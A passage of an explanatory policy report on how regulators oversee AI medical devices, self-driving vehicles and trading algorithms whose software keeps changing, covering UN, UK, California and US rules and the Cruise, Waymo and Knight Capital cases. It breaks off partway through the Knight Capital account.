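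Recalls are more ambiguous evidence. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These early recalls suggest that review before sale missed some faults, but also that the faults were found later.

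Others think the existing system is adequate. *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from the device industry's trade association, AdvaMed, stresses that AI devices are already subject to the rules on adverse events and quality systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability arrangements for AI devices as "strong", partly because the agency can issue recalls and withdraw authorization, but these powers don't help when a device's performance declines and nobody reports it.

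The Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends extra monitoring only for devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This would direct limited resources to the devices that need them most, if the definition of "unpredictable" includes drift.

The FDA has acknowledged the problem. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses plans for detecting changes in data and responding to safety problems during use. In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, how to detect drift, and what should trigger a response. Neither document requires makers to monitor their devices.

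## How is a self-driving vehicle approved when its software keeps changing?

Under rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, a regulator approves a self-driving vehicle largely by judging the company's safety processes and its written argument that the vehicle is safe. Test results support that argument but aren't enough for approval on their own. After approval, the company has to monitor its vehicles on the road and decide whether each software update needs the regulator's permission. The United States helped write these rules, but its federal regulator doesn't approve vehicles or their driving software before sale.

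### The 2026 UN rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body within the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two parallel texts on June 24, 2026. Both cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over.

The two texts fall under different treaties, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, which belong to a 1958 agreement and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, and it binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law.

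Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter expected wait of roughly a month.

Both texts require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and without unreasonable risk, but neither sets a numerical threshold for this. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley quotes a provision from the January draft that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Regulators therefore need another way to decide whether a vehicle is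 safe enough.

### How a company makes its case

A company first needs a safety management system, a set of processes for finding, reducing and tracking risks during development, production and use on the road. The system also covers suppliers. Auditors from inside and outside the company check these processes periodically. The audits are useful for a changing product because the same processes will shape later versions of the software. However, a company with good processes can still make a bad decision, so an audit is only indirect evidence that any one version is safe.

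The evidence about the vehicle itself goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company first defines the conditions in which the system may drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and lighting. It then makes claims about safety in those conditions and supports each with reasoning and evidence.

Suppose a company claims that its self-driving taxi safely avoids pedestrians at night. It might divide this into smaller claims, for example, that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing at 80 meters and that the taxi can stop within that distance at its permitted speed. Sensor tests would support the first claim and braking tests the second. A reviewer can then ask what happens in rain, or whether the company tested with children as well as adults. If the company later replaces the detection software, the reviewer can use the list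 of claims to see which evidence is out of date.

The evidence has to come from three kinds of testing:

- Virtual testing puts the software in simulated traffic. A company can run millions of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but the results are only as good as the simulation. The company must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits.
- Track testing uses a real vehicle on a closed course, where engineers can repeat a situation such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van. They can stage only a small number of situations.
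- Road testing exposes the vehicle to real traffic, including events that nobody thought to simulate. Dangerous events are rare, though, and engineers can't safely create them on demand.

Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, says the principle is that no single method is sufficient. The methods can also be used to check each other. If a car brakes later on the track than in the simulator, the company has reason to doubt its other simulated results. Regulators can ask for demonstrations or further tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

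After approval, the company must monitor its vehicles in service and report certain events. Sandhu and colleagues list these events, which include collisions, emergency maneuvers and driving outside the permitted conditions. The company must report critical events promptly and send data on safety performance every year. Each vehicle must record safety-related data, and the company must be able to disable the driving system remotely.

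Monitoring is the part of the framework best suited to detecting drift, but a company that waits for crashes will notice it late. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulation documents. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of human drivers. They tested how well two measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but an automated system may make different mistakes from a human, so the same measures could miss some of its failures.

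### Why the drafters relied less on pass/fail tests

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records the remark but gives no detailed reasons. Regulators and their advisers had made the same argument before.

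HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which the British government commissioned, advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and engineers had no standard method for showing that it was safe. With a safety case, a company could use whatever method suited its design. Because fully automated driving systems are so complex, European Union rules require manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

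Just as developers can fit medical software to a reused set of test patients, they can fit driving software to a fixed set of tests without making it safer in other situations.

Safety cases have weaknesses. The company writes the argument about its own product, and it usually understands the software much better than the official who reviews it. Two officials may disagree about which risks are unreasonable. Such disagreements matter more under the 1958 agreement, because a lenient authority's approval is valid in other countries too. To encourage consistency, the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles submitted a guidance document in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers the structure of safety cases and the evidence for each requirement. Britain has pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

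China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's national rules would build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published a mandatory standard on July 30, 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### How much a clean record can prove

Even a very long road test gives limited evidence about rare events such as deaths. Suppose a vehicle has an unknown probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

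To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, *n* miles without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

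Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

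A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the vehicles were safer than human drivers. Showing that they are better than humans, not just no worse, generally takes even more driving. More simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the bound would then apply to the simulated world, and the company would still have to show that rare accidents are as frequent there as on real roads.

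### What driverless fleets have shown

Companies can learn more quickly from less severe crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, compares 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

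These differences are large enough that modest errors in the estimates for human drivers probably wouldn't reverse them. Such errors are possible because the police never hear about many minor crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The results apply only to one company's system, in the places and conditions in which its taxis drove.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even no deaths in 56.7 million miles would show only that the death rate is below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly five times the rate for human drivers in the RAND calculation. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but that is an inference from serious-injury crashes to fatal ones.

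The software also changed while the fleet was collecting those miles, a problem the Congressional Research Service has raised about automated cars in general. The 3/*n* bound assumes the same failure rate in every mile. If a company treated each update as a new driver, it would have to restart its mileage count each time. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would then need 55 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles on one version, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long.

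Restarting the mileage count from zero after each update is usually too strict, since most of the software stays the same and an update often fixes a known fault. But pooling the miles from all versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 10 serious crashes in 50 million miles, and a new version then doubles the rate. Over its first 5 million miles, the company should expect two serious crashes instead of one. Two crashes would raise the overall rate by only 9%, and even the old version would have about a one-in-four chance of two or more over that distance, so nobody could tell from the crash record alone that the update was dangerous. The company would need to find out before release, by running both versions through the same simulated and track tests, or soon afterwards, from warning signs such as hard braking.

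### How updates reach approved vehicles

An older rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), governs software updates for both ordinary and automated cars in the countries that apply it. Since January 2021, it has required manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking, recording and safely installing updates. An approval authority examines these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, according to a presentation by Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company.

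Before each update, the manufacturer must consider whether the approval documents would need changing, whether the old test results would still apply to the modified vehicle, and whether any change to its functions would affect the approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer takes it to the authority, which can extend the approval to cover the new software and may ask for more tests first. Otherwise the manufacturer can release it.

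For example, a company could normally change the colors on a taxi's passenger screen without an extension. If it changed how early the taxi brakes for pedestrians, the old braking results would no longer describe the vehicle, and the company would have to go back to the authority. In both cases, the company must record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed the company's own checks.

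A code called the RXSWIN, short for "RX software identification number", ties the software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so the steering software has an R79 code. The testing company UL explains that an inspector can read the code from the vehicle to find out which approval applies. The code identifies an approved configuration, so it doesn't necessarily change with every small fix. The software company itemis notes that the manufacturer must therefore be able to show which software versions each code covers.

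The original regulation let manufacturers declare their software versions to the authority instead of storing these codes in the vehicle. A newer version of the regulation makes the codes mandatory for updates to vehicles already registered, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This should help inspectors, because two cars of the same model and year may look identical but run different software.

Under a change plan, the FDA agrees to updates in advance, whereas an authority applying Regulation 156 considers a significant update after the company has developed it. Both systems depend on the company to classify its own changes honestly. A company that wrongly decides an update is minor may release it without the authority reviewing it.

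This sorting is harder for an end-to-end system, in which one AI model does all the driving, from reading the camera images to choosing what to do. With separate components, a company can often say that an update affects lane changes but not braking, whereas retraining a single model can slightly alter its response to almost anything. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that failures in such systems are also harder to reproduce and trace to a cause, and proposed studying whether these systems need their own requirements.

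The same month, the Netherlands suggested an alternative in which manufacturers would run an "AI management system" covering their data, model development, testing and change control, and regulators would not have to give a new approval for each model update. Companies could fix faults sooner, but oversight would depend even more on audits of their processes. The drafting group still lists "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

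The UN framework assumes that a vehicle will not change its driving behavior by learning on the road in real time, and Sandhu and colleagues treat this as a prohibition. A company can still train a new version on data from its fleet and send it out as an update, which lets engineers test the new version before any passenger rides with it.

### The American approach

American companies certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards have to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so it is hard to include a judgment about "unreasonable risk" in them. Sidley also notes that the US has no federal regulation for automated driving systems like the EU's. A company whose vehicle meets the existing standards can therefore sell it, and later change its driving software, without giving NHTSA a safety case. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and seeking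 recalls. Some states require permits before driverless vehicles can use their roads.

*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, a November 2026 comparison of five jurisdictions, lists software update management as a requirement in the EU, China and Japan, but not in the United States. American companies can therefore correct a fault without waiting for an official to extend an approval. But a harmful update can also reach every vehicle in a fleet before NHTSA has examined any evidence about it.

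In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comment on whether the draft UN rules were technically sound and whether they conflicted with US standards (*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*). As a party to the 1998 agreement, the United States is expected to consider adopting all or part of the final text, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't write that text into its regulations.

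On July 31, NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases and monitoring after deployment. Public comments are open until July 2027, and the guidance would remain voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, would go further by expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replacing differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

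## Who is answerable when a vehicle drives itself badly?

Companies increasingly have to answer for how their vehicles drive themselves. A 2024 British law will protect the person in the car from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself, and make a company responsible instead. In California, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can now send a notice to its manufacturer. US federal law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so a company has to recall software with a safety defect, even if an update can fix it.

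### The British Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The authorization specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself.

Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard for authorization. The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. Its duty continues after approval, so it is responsible if an update makes the car drive worse or if the roads change in ways the software can't handle.

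Some vehicles will need a person on board who can take over. Part 2 of the Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. The user-in-charge commits no offense because of how the car drives, but still has a driver's other duties, such as being sober and holding a license. The car can issue a "transition demand", a warning that the person must take control within a set time. The immunity generally ends when that time runs out, although the car must still deal safely with a person who fails to respond.

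Other vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. The government can set up a licensing scheme for their operators, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. One company might be both the operator and the self-driving entity, or a taxi firm might operate cars for which another company is the self-driving entity.

| What happens | Who answers for it |
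|---|---|
| A car runs a red light while driving itself | The self-driving entity |
| The user-in-charge is drunk | The user-in-charge |
| The user-in-charge ignores a transition demand, and the car later commits an offense | Usually the user-in-charge, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
| A driverless taxi breaks down and nobody responds | The licensed operator |
| Someone sends out an empty car with no authorized system or licensed operator | The person who sent it, who commits a crime |

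The self-driving entity doesn't face the charge that a human driver would have faced. If a car runs a red light, the government can order the entity to take steps to prevent similar infractions, compensate people who were harmed, or pay a penalty. Regulations may link the penalty to the entity's turnover. If the operator's failure was the only cause, the government can't use these powers against the entity, but it can act against the operator. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorization after a single infraction, and it can suspend the authorization on suspicion while it investigates.

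A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or incomplete safety information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate, complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the offense are guilty too. These penalties suit a system that relies on companies' own evidence, as safety cases do, though a company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

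Most of this is not yet in operation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services took effect on May 15, 2026. From January 7, 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" to market a vehicle only if the government has listed or authorized it as able to drive itself. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft closed in September 2026. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Nobody can say yet how well the division of responsibility works, because no user-in-charge has relied on the immunity and no company has faced these sanctions.

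### California's notices and permits

Under a state law, AB 1777, California police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer when they observe an alleged traffic violation. A Department of Motor Vehicles memo, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives July 1, 2026 as the start date. An officer who has stopped an empty car can leave the notice with its registration papers or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

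The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car's driving endangered people. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a statement quoted in The Washington Times (2026). These powers matter more than a traffic fine would, since a large company could pay fines indefinitely without correcting its software. However, the DMV relies on the manufacturer to forward the notices, though a company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

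The DMV adopted the detailed rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver on board and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each stage requires at least 50,000 miles, and the company must also prepare a safety case. That mileage is far too small to measure the rate of deaths, which RAND calculated would take hundreds of millions of miles, but it may expose more common faults.

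The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. A regulator that can only suspend a permit may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. With these narrower limits, the DMV could, for example, keep cars off streets near schools until the company fixes a fault that affects children.

### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, learns about many automated-vehicle crashes through an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to named companies and covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash.

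A company has five days to report a crash involving a driverless system if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. It reports many of the less serious crashes monthly. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash, even from an unverified news story. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

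NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 50 reported crashes may therefore be safer than one with 10. The order also covers only crashes, so a car that repeatedly breaks a traffic law without crashing doesn't trigger a report.

If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must conduct a recall. The owner of an ordinary car usually takes it to a dealer for repair. A company that owns a driverless fleet can repair every car remotely, sometimes before it has filed the recall. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow a car but not stop it at a flooded lane on a faster road. The company had already installed an interim remedy on all the affected cars, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

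Even when the cars already have the new software, the recall puts the defect and its cause on public record, and NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked.

### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

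A human driver caused the first impact, and many drivers might not have avoided the second. But a careful driver would probably not have moved the car without first finding out where the woman was.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown all of the footage at the meeting. The DMV received the full video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

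In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it properly. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators, but did not conclude that employees had intended to deceive them.

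Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension. In November 2023, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a crash. In September 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

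The software fault was fairly easy to correct, but it was harder for Cruise to regain the trust of officials who depended on it for almost everything they knew about its cars. Without the full video, the DMV might have treated the crash as mainly the human driver's fault and left the other taxis on the road with the same software. Britain's heavier penalty for withholding information is designed for such a case, although it would apply only if a similar incident followed the false account.

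### Waymo: a recall that did not end the problem

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its taxis already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Combined with the new method, these features unintentionally caused taxis to pass school buses that were loading children. A taxi would stop, wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

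Waymo describes this sequence in its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of the fleet received the software in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that taxis were passing school buses more often. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

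Waymo said the update had made its taxis better than human drivers at handling school buses, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded the taxis still passing illegally. The school district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were traveling to and from school.

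The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, describes a January 12 incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty self-driving taxi stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

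The immediate cause of this incident was different from the one Waymo had fixed. The taxi stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Waymo is answerable either way, because it runs both the software and the remote assistance. If these roles were split between two companies under the British Act, the government would have to decide whether the assistant's mistake was the whole cause or whether the software should have refused to pass a bus with its stop arms out. California's new rules include training standards for remote assistants, which would address only the human error.

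On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

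The fix did not stop taxis from passing school buses. It may still have corrected the original fault, since the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and NHTSA's comparison covers a much longer period afterwards. The lack of citations since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for the summer and some illegal passes, including the first known incident, don't lead to a citation. To measure the effect of the fix, NHTSA would need to know how often the taxis met stopped school buses and how often they failed to wait, both before and after it.

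### Applying the same idea to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions for a user, such as finding a flight and paying for it. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes dividing responsibility for agents roughly as the British Act does for cars. Responsibility would shift from an agent's user to its developers as the agent decides more for itself.

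Interface describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At the highest, it pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement, and the developers bear more of the liability. An agent could also hand a decision back to its user, much as a car issues a transition demand. Interface mainly addresses compensation for harm, whereas the 2024 Act covers criminal immunity and regulatory sanctions. The closest British model for compensation is a 2018 law under which an insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

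Interface acknowledges limits to the comparison. Cars operate in a fairly bounded domain, and the British system has little evidence behind it. The user of an authorized car can rely on the government's approval, but agents have no equivalent approval, so users would need to choose them more carefully. A rule that less control always means less liability could also encourage people to deploy highly autonomous agents and disclaim the results. Interface therefore wants users to keep some responsibility for deciding to deploy an agent.

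Roads also have settled rules of conduct. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, so a camera can show that a driverless taxi broke the rule without anyone having to understand its software. Some things an AI agent might do, such as breaking into another company's computers, would be just as clearly illegal. But there are no comparable rules for how hard an agent may bargain with a seller, or when it should stop and ask about an ambiguous instruction. A regulator would have to decide what the agent should have done before it could punish such behavior as an infraction.

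A car is also easy to identify. It has a license plate and a registered owner, and Waymo could list every vehicle that had the faulty software. People dealing with an AI agent online may not know that it is one, let alone who runs it. One company may have trained the model, another may have connected it to a browser and a payment system, and the user may have written the instructions. That user has more influence than a taxi passenger, who chooses little beyond the destination.

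Interface recommends logging agents' decisions and labeling their actions, which would make it easier to trace harm to a particular agent and the companies behind it. Interface leaves open what would count as being "in charge" of an agent, since an agent has no obvious equivalent of steering and braking.

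## How are trading algorithms kept within limits while they run?

Trading algorithms determine when to buy or sell shares and other investments, at what price and in what quantity. Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States let firms run these programs without approving each one first, but firms must test their own algorithms, block orders that exceed limits on price and size, and watch their trading as it happens.

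A limit of this kind works even if nobody knows what an algorithm will do next, so it can help in situations that nobody tested. A block on orders above €200,000 applies whether the order comes from a typing mistake, a software fault or a strategy that a program learned from data. But the firm has to choose a sensible number and apply it at the right point, and two expensive failures show how hard that is.

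### The European rules

The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. Britain kept them after leaving the EU. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains how to apply the EU rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

Articles 5 to 8 cover testing and launch. A firm must check that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. The firm runs these tests on systems separate from its live trading, and also checks that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange. Someone chosen by senior management then authorizes the launch and every substantial update. ESMA counts any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior as a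 material change, and warns that small changes can add up.

Before launch, the firm also limits the number of different investments the algorithm may trade, the number of exchanges it may use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of the positions it may build up. These limits should be cautious even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. A driverless taxi company may similarly start with a few cars on a few streets.

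Article 9 requires a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, controls and compliance, and write a report that senior management must approve. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report too. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

As part of this assessment, Article 10 requires stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm whose systems handled at most 5 million messages in a day would test them with 10 million. This mainly tests capacity, since an algorithm could process every message on time and still make bad trades. After six calm months, a crisis could also push volumes above twice the previous peak.

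Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every exchange. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping the rest. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late may still own billions of euros of unwanted shares.

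Article 15 requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on each order before it reaches the market. Article 16 requires the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm while it runs. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to buy 60,000 shares in a company whose price is about €50. Buying them all at once could push the price up, so the broker's algorithm divides this "parent" order into 60 "child" orders of 1,000 shares each and sends them out over the day. RTS 6 leaves the figures to each firm, so the limits here are only illustrations:

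| Check | The broker's limit | This order | What the check would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last price (€48.50 to €51.50) | €50.10 | A price of €501, after someone misplaces a decimal point |
| Maximum value | €200,000 per child order | €50,100 | The whole €3 million order going out at once |
| Maximum volume | 5,000 shares per child order | 1,000 shares | An order for 50,100 shares, if the software confuses euros with shares |
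| Message limit | 100 messages a second | 3 messages (one new order and two price changes) | A loop that places and cancels thousands of orders |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 80 runs, then automatic shutdown | 60 runs | A fault that keeps buying after the algorithm has filled the order |

The throttle reduces the damage from a fault but doesn't eliminate it. If the software stopped counting the shares it had bought, it would send 80 child orders before shutting down, leaving the broker with 20,000 unwanted shares worth about €1 million. A tighter throttle of 50 runs would stop the fault sooner but would also interrupt the fund's legitimate order.

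ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order as well as the child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. That comparison would stop the faulty algorithm at 60,000 shares.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and bought software

ESMA distinguishes two kinds of pre-trade control. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it or get around it by splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may continue. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. It suggests that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again, so that traders don't dismiss warnings by habit.

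Firms sometimes have a good reason to send an order that a hard block has stopped. RTS 6 allows them to override the block for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk managers verify the trade and a designated person authorizes it. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set the limits together, because traders have a reason to prefer loose ones.

Many firms buy algorithms from other companies, but ESMA says they remain "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. Each firm must understand the software well enough to oversee it, have access to test records, and be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. This gives regulators one company to hold to account, but a small firm could struggle to comply if its supplier won't reveal how the software works.

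RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but its rules apply to algorithms that use it. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, and that conventional software then acts on those signals, often without human intervention. It tells firms to consider the full range of signals when they set their limits. This is difficult when a model can produce unexpected signals, but the hard block on the resulting order works the same way as for any other program.

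### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The broker or dealer is therefore responsible for the risk controls, whoever wrote the algorithm.

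A broker needs controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. It also needs controls against mistaken orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set limits on price or size. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must personally certify that they comply.

The European rules overlap with these duties. A European firm that gives clients direct access must run their orders through its own checks, even if the clients have checks too. But RTS 6 goes into more detail than the American rule about how to test and launch an algorithm, and explicitly requires a kill function. The American rule leaves more of the method to brokers, so they can adapt more easily to new technology but can also more easily leave a gap in their controls.

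### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back almost a decade.

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many of an order's shares had already been bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg could not stop once an order was filled.

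In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused a setting that had once switched that function on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

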